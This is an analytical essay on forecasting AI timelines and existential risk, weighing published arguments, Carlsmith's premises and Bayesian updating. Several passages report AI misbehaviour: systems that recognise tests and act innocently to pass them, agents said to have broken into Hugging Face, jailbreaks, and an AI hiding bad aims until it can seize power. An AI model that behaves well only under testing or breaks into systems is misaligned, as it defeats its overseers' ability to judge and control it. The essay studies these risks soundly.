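METR's finding also surprised Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. A year earlier, progress had been slower than he expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought METR's time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was less than half that. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

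Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Six months is unusually short for a forecast of catastrophe, but he gave no probability in that statement, so it can't be scored even after the six months are over.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and that some people are now overreacting. He also argues that the report should have surprised people less, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. Todd's finding that company leaders were only a little too optimistic partly supports this argument. But the companies' claims were hard to check, so it was reasonable to give the same claim more weight once an independent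 group had examined internal data.

The evidence from other companies is less dramatic. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published its own study later in November, with more data than Anthropic had allowed METR to release. The study found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, although many OpenAI employees used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasters have been overestimating AI. It compares "AI 2027" and extensions of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

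Naam and Todd can both be right about the past. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on well-defined tests, and some overestimated how much of that ability would carry over to messier work. Accurate forecasts about one kind of task are therefore little evidence of accuracy about the other. Which record matters more depends on how much of AI research consists of tasks with clear measures of success.

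### What can a track record prove?

Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, tested how accurate expert judgement is over longer periods. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), he and his colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and which countries' borders would change, over the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

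Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where specialists had no advantage at short range. So expertise can still improve forecasts 25 years ahead, at least on some subjects, and short-range results give some indication of which ones.

By that standard, the experts' advantage on the tournament's AI questions is a modest reason to prefer their views on AI's long-term progress, and a much weaker reason to prefer their views on extinction, which also depends on politics, safety research and how people respond to danger. Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely. AI changes quickly, and an intelligence explosion would alter how it changes, so forecasts of its effects could become unreliable in much less than 25 years.

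The direction of past errors is not a safe guide either. Simon and many others expected human-level AI far too early, while the forecasters of 2022 expected much slower progress on tests than occurred. A forecaster who added twenty years to every date to avoid Simon's error would have done badly in the 2020s, and the case for halving every date now rests on just a few years of evidence, most of it about tests.

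Frequent revision is also hard to interpret. Good forecasters update when they learn something, and if the evidence had changed, keeping the same dates would have been a worse sign. But forecasts can also swing back and forth because the forecaster has no reliable way to estimate an important quantity and overreacts to each new measurement.

The AI Futures Project's revisions show signs of both. The project publishes its reasons and mistakes, so readers can see why its forecasts changed. In December 2025 it moved its dates years later because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation. In November 2026 it moved them earlier after raising its estimate of much the same quantity. A sound forecaster would make these revisions if the quantity matters that much, but nobody has measured it well, and another study could change the dates again. The project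 reported slightly more confidence in August, shortly before its largest change of the year, which suggests that it had underestimated this uncertainty.

Whether a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027 will be only a weak test of their latest forecast. If one forecaster gives this a 60% chance and another gives it 45%, they give 40% and 55% chances to its not happening, so that outcome would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only about 1.4. The project's forecast also assumes that neither companies nor governments will slow development substantially, so if either does before then, the outcome won't test the forecast.

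## Can predictions that it will go well or badly be assessed at all?

At the end of 2027, people should be able to check whether a superhuman AI researcher has arrived. Checking whether superhuman AI is good or bad for humanity is much harder, because clear evidence may come too late to use, and there may be nobody left to examine it. Some writers conclude that nobody can predict the outcome and that any probability for it is a guess. Others think we can say a good deal about the outcome without knowing the details.

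### The case for unpredictability

Vinge thought we would be unable to predict minds greater than ours. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a magazine version of his essay, he describes science-fiction writers who tried to work out what technology might do and felt "an opaque wall across the future". He distinguishes a mind that merely runs faster than ours from one that is better in kind. A dog's mind running at very high speed would probably not reach a human insight in a thousand years, and we may be in the dog's position relative to a better mind. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) points out an awkward consequence, which is that any route to disaster people can describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find.

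But Vinge made several predictions himself. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, that competition would make its arrival impossible to prevent, and that nobody could keep such a mind confined. He also named human extinction as one possible result. So his wall hides the details of the future more than its general shape. Similarly, a contributor to an early online discussion of his essay argued that a butterfly understands almost nothing about people, but its habit of avoiding large animals is still the right response to a child with a net.

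The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that we can't predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. He reasoned that new knowledge strongly affects history, and that we can't predict what we will discover because anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it.

Popper accepted that social scientists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. A drug company cannot know today which molecule will cure a disease, but it can be fairly sure that most of the molecules it tests will fail. For AI, his argument means that nobody can foresee how researchers might learn to control superhuman systems, or what weapons those systems might invent. Both optimists and pessimists should therefore be less confident, because neither can know whether someone will discover a way to make AI safe.

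In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen writes that nobody who saw the first printing presses could really foresee their effects. Printing enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also helped bring about the Wars of Religion and spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He thinks people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology imperfectly, but no one is good at predicting even the medium-term ones. He concludes that all specific scenarios, including human extinction, are pretty unlikely, and calls this position radical agnosticism. He adds that people who argue about AI for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a changed world that still functions.

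That last point is a useful warning about how people arrive at high estimates. The printing press is weaker evidence. A thoughtful person in 1450 might have predicted that books would become cheap and that rulers and churches would find it harder to control what people read, even though nobody could have predicted the Wars of Religion. Cowen also makes a medium-term forecast, that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. He could defend it by saying that past technologies mostly did more good than harm, but then he has to explain why AI belongs in that reference class.

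### Does not knowing make the safe outcome likely?

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander gives the example of an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, but nobody would take that as a reason to relax.

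Alexander then considers three ways to strengthen Cowen's argument. One is to start from a low base rate, since none of about a hundred major inventions has killed everyone. He replies that, by his count, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times and wiped it out every time, which gives a base rate of about 100%. Another is to say that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. Alexander objects that anyone could then halve the risk from the starship by inventing another hundred stories about friendly aliens. The last is to treat the chance as zero until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander says that early in 2020 doctors treated the lack of studies on whether the new coronavirus spread between people as evidence that it didn't.

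These replies show that ignorance doesn't make extinction unlikely, but they don't establish how likely it is. Alexander's estimate is 33%, which he supports only by saying that he has thought about the question a lot. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true. This rule has the same flaw as counting scenarios, because the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Extinction, a golden age and something in between can't each have a 50% chance. We also aren't totally ignorant in the starship example, which alarms us because we know that the ship's builders have far more powerful technology than we do.

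Alexander is also a little unfair to Cowen, whose argument for going ahead with AI does not depend on AI being safe. Cowen thinks the stability of recent decades is ending anyway, so refusing to build AI would not preserve it. He commits the fallacy when he treats extinction as a "distant possibility" like any other imaginable future.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if people really knew nothing about how AI would turn out, they should expect a bad outcome. The world suits people because human intelligence has shaped it for human purposes, and most other ways of arranging it would contain little that people value. He also objected to treating extinction as one specific scenario, since many stories could end in it. Suppose there are a thousand possible stories about AI, each with a 0.1% chance. Each is very unlikely, as Cowen says, but if two hundred of them end in extinction, the chance of extinction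 is 20%.

This is a good answer to Cowen's claim about specific scenarios. The claim about arrangements of the world is less convincing, because it treats the future as a random draw. People choose which AI systems to build, and mostly try to choose ones that do what they want. The dispute is about whether they will succeed, and we can't settle that by counting possible worlds. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* avoids the problem by claiming only that a terrible outcome is possible, without giving a probability.

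### Predicting the winner without the moves

In 2008, Yudkowsky used chess to make the best-known reply to Vinge. He could not predict the former world champion Garry Kasparov's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov. But he could predict with great confidence that Kasparov would beat an amateur.

This kind of uncertainty differs from randomness. Suppose you think Kasparov is equally likely to make any of three moves. If you replaced him with a die that chose among the same three moves, your forecasts of each move would be just as accurate, but the die would lose far more often. Knowing that Kasparov is a strong player therefore helps you predict the result of the game in a way that your forecasts of single moves don't. Similarly, people might be able to predict that a superhuman AI would achieve its goals without being able to predict any single action it would take.

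The example works because we know what Kasparov is trying to do and because only one player can win. If he were teaching a child and wanted her to win, his skill would make his defeat more likely. Nobody yet knows how to tell what goals, if any, the training of a superhuman system would produce. Many human dealings also differ from chess in that both sides can gain, as when two people trade, so we can't conclude that one will be ruined because the other is cleverer.

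Pessimists usually answer that we don't need to know the AI's goal, because more power helps with almost any goal. This supports part of their case, but they still have to show that the AI would pursue long-term goals and that its pursuit of power would bring it into conflict with people. They also have to show that its greater ability would outweigh people's initial advantages, since even Kasparov would lose to a decent amateur if he started with only a king and two pawns.

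### Are risk estimates too unreliable to guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: similar past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgement backed by a good record.

They think none of these works for human extinction from AI. In their view, we can't learn anything from past animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A theory can help with asteroids because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen, but there is no comparable theory of AI. And an excellent record of forecasting elections would give us no reason to believe someone who predicted that aliens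 would land within a year.

Ordinary track records also can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two people who forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so would give 1% to a one-in-a-million event. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and even then their scores barely differ. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more, it would take about a hundred million.

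This result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If the second forecaster made 300 unrelated forecasts of 1% and none of the events happened, we could be suspicious, because there would be only a 5% chance of that if the forecasts were right. So we can test whether people exaggerate small risks by asking them only about small risks. But it is still doubtful whether skill at forecasting floods and bank failures would carry over to AI.

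Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers may take "negligible" to mean different things. Numbers also make it easier to see when opinions change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. In the same weeks, the magazine Foreign Policy wrote that Moscow "probably won't" move on Ukraine, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility".

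The example shows that people can make useful forecasts of unusual events. But those forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border and knew the answer within three months. Hickman's stronger suggestion is to forecast the events that would come before a catastrophe and track who is consistently wrong about them. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they accept that a good record on AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting further milestones.

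They are less cautious about their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if forecasts of that risk are so unreliable. They say that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers, but those who oppose restrictions don't. That is a political principle about who must make the case, and it doesn't make a low estimate any more accurate than a high one.

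### A pessimistic argument, step by step

We can test specific arguments more easily than the general question. One of the most careful pessimistic arguments comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

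| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making AI that looks attractive to use but would seek power in unintended ways | 40% |
| Some of the AI in use does seek power, and causes more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
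| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the future | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith calls the estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Progress since 2021 has made the first two premises look much more likely. Carlsmith doubted the second because companies might get most of the benefits from collections of specialised tools that do not plan. That now seems less likely, because companies have put so much effort into building AI agents. If the first two premises are each now at 95% and the others stay the same, the total rises to about 9%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the later premises, for which there is less evidence.

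The sixth premise depends partly on values. Someone who thinks that AI systems would create a wonderful future on their own could accept the other five premises and still deny that the outcome would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this possibility but doubts that intelligent systems would adopt good goals just because those goals are right. No experiment can fully settle a premise like this, but its probability is high, so it has little effect on the total.

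Multiplying many steps can make an estimate too low. People are reluctant to say they are nearly certain of anything, so each extra step tends to reduce the total. Someone who never goes above 90% will give an argument with six steps at most a 53% chance, and the same argument split into twenty steps at most 12%. People also find it hard to judge each step as if the earlier ones had come true. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance, but the second has an 80% chance if the first happens. The chance of both is 40%, but a person who forgets the connection will say 25%. Finally, the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. For example, a careless company could use dangerous AI that didn't look attractive to use. Carlsmith therefore describes his total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

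To check for these effects, he restated the argument with fewer premises, and in a positive form, about how likely we are to be fine. He also warns against using too few premises, because with only one or two, people can overlook how many things have to happen.

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent steps, and for each we think it equally likely that the true chance is 10% or 90%. The average risk across the eight possible combinations is 12.5%. But in seven of them, at least one step has only a 10% chance, so the risk is 8.1% or less. On these assumptions, we probably live in a low-risk world, but someone who has to bet on the outcome should still use 12.5%, because there is a one-in-eight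 chance that the risk is 73%.

Listing many routes to disaster raises the estimated probability, whereas multiplying many steps lowers it. If someone describes ten independent routes and gives each a 2% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 18%. People find it hard to give less than a per cent or two to a story they have just heard in detail, so a writer can push the total as high as they like by inventing more routes. The routes may also not be independent. If they all require the same kind of carelessness, they will tend to happen together or not at all, and the chance of at least one will be lower.

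The forecaster Nuño Sempere was uneasy that his colleagues so readily dismissed multi-step estimates as biased. Such an estimate may be low because the method is flawed, or because a catastrophe really does require many things to go wrong. Sempere thinks forecasters should give some weight to both explanations, and he suspects there is more truth to the second than pessimists admit. His own estimate of the risk was about 10%.

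Sempere was also uneasy about arguments that start from an AI with unlimited ability. They hold that such an AI would be very dangerous, and that AI will keep improving, so it will eventually become very dangerous. He accepted this but doubted that it tells us much about the AI of the next few decades. Dangers that would be overwhelming in the limit may first appear in a weaker form that people can learn from. A fast transition would leave less time to learn from them, so his reply is strongest if progress is gradual.

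Sempere also worries that people hear a lopsided set of arguments, because a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous and no comparable group has spent as long looking for arguments on the other side. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else. Carlsmith has a similar worry about himself, since most of the people he discusses the subject with took it up because it worries them. Winning most of the debates is therefore weaker evidence for the arguments than it seems, though this doesn't show that they are wrong.

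### An optimistic argument, by the same standard

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 essay that AI is easy to control. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, in which Steven Byrnes disagrees with them. Their case has roughly four parts:

- Developers can read and change every number inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a human brain.
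- Training removes harmful tendencies, since it adjusts the whole system whenever the system behaves badly.
- AI learns human values early, before it becomes dangerous, because they are everywhere in the text it trains on.
- These advantages will continue to hold as AI becomes more capable.

The first part is true, but *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* says that there is a huge gap between having a system's numbers and knowing what is going on inside it. People could probably learn to read the numbers eventually, but the essay argues that they may not do so before they need to.

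The second part depends on what training can detect. Training will tend to weaken a harmful plan that affects a system's answers, but it has nothing to correct if the system behaves perfectly during training and intends to do otherwise later. Belrose and Pope think that training would remove such a plan anyway, because training acts on everything inside the system. Byrnes points out that people can keep a secret desire for years while still learning. Some more recent systems behave differently when they are being watched. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, who found that AI systems can recognise tests and act innocently to pass ones they would otherwise fail. This counts against the second part, though it doesn't show that such behaviour would survive better training.

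Models can discuss moral questions in detail, which is good evidence that they know a lot about human values. It is less clear that they act on this knowledge. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though they presumably "knew" that people disapprove of break-ins. Users can also get models to misbehave with specially written requests, known as jailbreaks. Belrose and Pope reply that a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI. That is fair, but it gives control to whoever writes the request.

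Each of these four parts could be likely without the risk being as low as 1%. A commenter on Byrnes's essay accepted many of the advantages that Belrose and Pope describe but saw no argument that they would bring the risk that low. If each part independently has a 95% chance of being true, there is an 81% chance that all four are true and a 19% chance that at least one is false. Reducing that 19% to 1% would require each part to have about a 99.75% chance of being true. But the biases that affect Carlsmith's total also apply here. The parts are probably connected, and things could go well even if one of them were false, so the risk is at most 19% on these assumptions.

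Both arguments therefore seem to support their conclusions less strongly than claimed when we read them as chains of steps, and for the same reasons. The optimistic argument also leaves out a step if we use it to predict that AI will go well in general, because easy control would help a dictator as much as anyone else. Nielsen thinks an obedient but extremely powerful system could do enormous damage in the wrong hands, so his main question is how much power AI gives to anyone.

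### Why the outcome may not show who was right

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and another gives 20%. These are their Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Humanity goes extinct | 0.98 | 0.64 |

The first forecaster gave humanity a 99% chance of survival and the second gave it 80%. If humanity goes extinct, the evidence will favour the second forecaster by a factor of 20, but nobody will be alive to assess it. If humanity survives, the first forecaster will get the better score, but the evidence will favour the first by a factor of only 1.24. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then put 55% on the first having been right. Humanity would have to survive about fourteen independent transitions of this kind for the evidence to favour the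 first forecaster by a factor of 20, and there will probably be only one.

Even 1.24 may be too high because only survivors can check the result, as with past prophecies of doom. Philosophers disagree about how much people should count their own survival as evidence.

The asymmetry also affects forecasters' incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring encourages people to exaggerate rare risks, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% if the event then happens. This is true of disasters with survivors who can score the forecasts, but nobody could do so after extinction, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would put the risk of extinction at 0%. The organisers of the 2022 tournament tried to address this by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. That gives forecasters a reason to think hard, but it could also reward them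 for agreeing on the wrong answer.

Warnings make the outcome harder to interpret because they can change it. Nielsen notes that any sufficiently strong argument for the danger would probably lead people to prevent it. If a forecast of 20% persuades governments to take precautions that reduce the risk to 1%, survival would not show whether the forecast was right when it was made. A forecaster can partly address this by stating which precautions the figure assumes. But another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that it is hard to say what taking no precautions with AI would mean, because companies have to make their systems controllable to sell them.

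These problems are less severe for outcomes short of extinction. If people permanently lost power to AI but survived, they could see that Carlsmith's fifth premise had come true. An optimistic forecast is harder to confirm because, as Carlsmith points out, a system with bad aims might behave well long after people begin to use it, until seizing power was worth the risk. Ten good years would be encouraging, but people would see much the same thing if the system were waiting for a chance to seize power.

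### What people can test beforehand

Anyone can already check much of Carlsmith's first two premises by looking at what AI systems can do and what companies choose to build. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks his argument into smaller claims, some of which researchers can test in the laboratory, such as the claim that some AI systems will be able to distinguish training from use. The study by Schoen and colleagues is evidence for a closely related claim, that some systems can detect when they are being tested.

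The third premise overlaps with Belrose and Pope's case, so the same experiments bear on both. Researchers can give a model a hidden goal and see whether colleagues with full access to the model's internals can find it. They can then try to train the goal away and check whether it is gone or the model has only learned to hide it. If finding and removing hidden goals became easy and stayed easy in each new generation of models, the third premise would look much less likely. Repeated failure would count heavily against the claim that AI is easy to control.

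Carlsmith's fourth premise has a measurable threshold of a trillion dollars of damage, and if he is right, smaller incidents should come first. Companies can also estimate in advance how often a system will misbehave. Suppose a certain kind of request has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. A company that tries 100 such requests will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but among 100,000 requests from users, there is an 86% chance of at least one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test request leads to a harmful answer, even if it has not yet done so. The requests with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk, and developers can use them to predict the risk from a thousand times as many requests.

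The method assumes that people will use the system much as the testers did. It could also fail if the system detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Developers can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic, but a superhuman system might detect differences between the tests and real use that the developers had not thought of.

Nobody can fully test the fifth premise in advance, because that would mean giving AI a real chance to take power. The last part of the optimistic case can't be fully tested in advance either, because it is about systems more capable than any that exist. Evidence from weaker systems can make either claim more or less likely. How much that evidence should count depends on how similar the later systems will be to the weaker ones, and a fast transition would leave little time to find out.

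## How should a forecaster arrive at a probability and keep it up to date?

Someone deciding now how much to spend on preparing for superhuman AI needs a probability before the evidence is complete. They can get one by listing the main courses that AI progress could take, forecasting each separately and combining the results. This shows which assumptions produce the answer, so other people can challenge them and the forecaster can revise them as new evidence arrives, but it can't make up for missing knowledge.

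### A worked forecast

The forecaster starts by choosing a milestone that other people could check. Small differences in its wording can change the forecast a great deal. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The time employers would need to adopt the machines probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap.

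Suppose the milestone is that outside auditors confirm, by the end of 2028, that AI systems have run a leading company's AI research for three months without human help, and that the company's models improved at least as fast as before. This milestone has a deadline, a test and a judge. If a company automated its research in secret, the milestone would not be met, so its probability should be a little lower than the probability of automation itself.

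Next, the forecaster lists the regimes, which must not overlap and must together cover every possibility. Here, the trend continues if the average pace of progress until the deadline is between half and twice the recent pace. Progress accelerates if the pace is higher and slows if it is lower. These boundaries are arbitrary, but fixing them beforehand prevents the forecaster from moving them later.

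The forecaster then gives each regime a weight and estimates the chance of reaching the milestone within it. Past cases and tests of how well different curves predict can help set the weights. Epoch AI, for example, fitted several curves to part of the data on AI progress and compared how well each predicted the rest. To estimate the chance within the continuing trend, the forecaster could start from Chan and colleagues' tentative extrapolations, in which AI can do AI research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The chance of reaching the milestone should be much lower than the chance that AI can do a single such project, because the milestone requires AI to do all of the research.

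These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Regime | Weight | Chance of the milestone | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 70% | 15% | 10.5 points |
| Progress accelerates | 20% | 80% | 16 points |
| Progress slows | 10% | 3% | 0.3 points |

The total is about 27%. About three-fifths of that comes from acceleration, even though the forecaster gives it only a one in five chance. Someone who considered only the most likely regime would have said 15%.

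### Updating on evidence

Suppose an outside group now finds that one company's models are improving twice as fast as before, much as METR did at Anthropic. The forecaster estimates how likely this finding would be in each regime and multiplies each estimate by that regime's old weight. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.27, makes the new weights add up to 100%.

| Regime | Old weight | Chance of the finding | Product | New weight |
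|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 70% | 0.2 | 0.14 | 52% |
| Progress accelerates | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 44% |
| Progress slows | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4% |

With the new weights, the chance of the milestone rises to about 43%. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so 0.02, 0.06 and 0.01 would have given the same result.

The likelihoods are hard to estimate because the same finding can have several causes. When progress seemed to speed up earlier in 2026, Todd considered three possible causes: Anthropic's Mythos model might be about five times larger than its predecessors, AI might be learning general skills for working independently, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers three times as productive. He thought the last two were less likely but couldn't rule them out. A forecaster who thinks a larger model could easily produce such a finding should raise the finding's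 likelihood under the continuing trend, which makes it weaker evidence of acceleration.

A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. If the forecaster updates on the study, then applies the same update again after reading another forecaster's revision based on it, the probability rises to 61%, even though the revision contains no new evidence.

Uneventful months are also evidence, though usually weak. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example from the war in Ukraine. One theory puts the chance that Putin will use a nuclear weapon at 2% each time the West sends a new kind of weapon, and the other puts it at zero. Someone who starts out thinking the theories equally likely should lower the probability of the first only to 48.5% after three new weapons bring no nuclear attack. Similarly, suppose the chance of seeing striking evidence of acceleration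 in any quarter is 20% if progress is accelerating, 5% if the trend continues and 2% if progress slows. A quarter without such evidence lowers the total probability from 27% to 25%. The probability within each regime should also fall as the deadline approaches.

People notice dramatic news more than its absence, so it helps to revise a forecast on a schedule. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to do so every quarter, and Lifland and colleagues published their August update even though their forecast dates had hardly changed.

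### How much depends on judgement

The arithmetic is exact, but every input is at least partly a judgement. The next table changes one input at a time. When the weight on acceleration changes, the weight on the continuing trend changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Change | Total before the finding | Total after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 43% |
| Acceleration has a weight of 10% | 20% | 31% |
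| Acceleration has a weight of 30% | 33% | 52% |
| Chance of the milestone is 25% if the trend continues | 34% | 49% |
| Chance of the milestone is 60% if progress accelerates | 23% | 35% |
| Chance of the finding is 0.4 if the trend continues | 27% | 34% |
| Chance of the finding is 0.1 if the trend continues | 27% | 53% |

Doubling the chance of the milestone if progress slows raises the forecast by less than half a percentage point, so that estimate doesn't need much time. The forecast depends most on the probability given to acceleration, which is also the input with the least data behind it. A fair summary of the updated forecast would be "about 40%, and reasonable people could say anything from 30% to 55%".

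### Allowing for a mistaken model

The forecast could also be wrong because the whole method is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the event and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

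Ord and colleagues look for flaws in the theory, the model and the calculations. In forecasts of AI, the theory might be that research speeds up when more labour is available, and the model might be the three regimes above. Calculation errors are common even in careful work. One study found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, mostly from rounding and copying. In work on AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse also gave a figure of ten-billion-fold growth that should have been ten-million-fold.

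A small chance of error hardly changes a moderate probability. Ord and colleagues give the example of a change from 10% to 10.001%. But the chance that a model of AI progress is badly wrong is surely much more than one in a thousand. If it is 20%, the forecast of 43% becomes 37% for someone who would say 10% without the model, and 47% for someone who would say 60%. Allowing for error can therefore move a moderate forecast up or down, but it moves extreme forecasts more predictably, away from 0% and 100%.

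Evidence about the event can also change how much a forecaster should trust their model. The AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group later inferred from METR's report. Suppose someone had been 80% confident in that model and thought the speed-up 20% likely if the model was wrong. If we take the model's figure as 4%, their confidence in it should have fallen to 44%. A second model helps if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions, because the two are then less likely to both be wrong.

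### Don't wait for evidence you already expect

Many people become much more worried about AI each time they try a new model, even if they had expected it to be about that good. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, noticed this in himself and thinks it is usually a mistake. Forecasters who expect to see some evidence, and know how it will change their probability, should make most of that change now.

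More exactly, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In the worked example, the finding had a 27% chance of appearing, which is the sum of the products in the table. The forecast rises to 43% if the finding appears and falls to 21% if it does not. The weighted average of these is 27%, the same as the original forecast. The forecast will probably fall, but the less likely rise would be larger, so the two balance.

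Carlsmith gives an example about GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Someone is 80% sure that it will be frighteningly capable, and would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. They should already say 42%, since 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 10% today because the danger doesn't yet feel real, they are ignoring what they already expect of GPT-6.

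The averaging rule also limits how much anyone can expect their probability to rise. If someone at 1% thought there was a 30% chance of later reaching 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 3% to the average, which is already too much. In general, the chance that a probability will ever grow to x times its present size is at most 1/x. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad once put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in five million. Someone who believes this should give at most a one in ten thousand chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. (Thorstad later called his figure too generous, and doubts that estimating this risk makes good methodological sense.)

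Carlsmith found that his own estimate of a 5% risk by 2070 failed a similar check. He had given a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI, which implied a risk of only about 8% if they did. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that.

A forecaster can apply this by imagining specific evidence. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, Carlsmith asks sceptics to imagine a future model that can solve Millennium Prize problems, and to say how likely that is and what they would then believe. AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, so people who wrote down their answers can now compare them with how they reacted.

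We shouldn't always defer to our future reactions, though. Someone afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate now. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more because he will have seen more evidence by then, but he calls this a judgement.

The same reasoning can show when a forecast is too unstable. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that a forecaster at 20% should see at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and that a forecaster at 30% should see at most a seven-eighths chance of falling to 20%. The chance of rising and then falling back ten times in a row is therefore below half a per cent. A forecaster with this record is probably overreacting to each piece of news.

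How much METR's November report should have changed a forecast also depends on what the forecaster expected. Someone who had thought it 90% likely that METR would confirm Anthropic's earlier statements should have changed their forecast very little when it did, but someone who had seriously doubted those statements had good reason to change theirs more.

### Finding out where forecasters disagree

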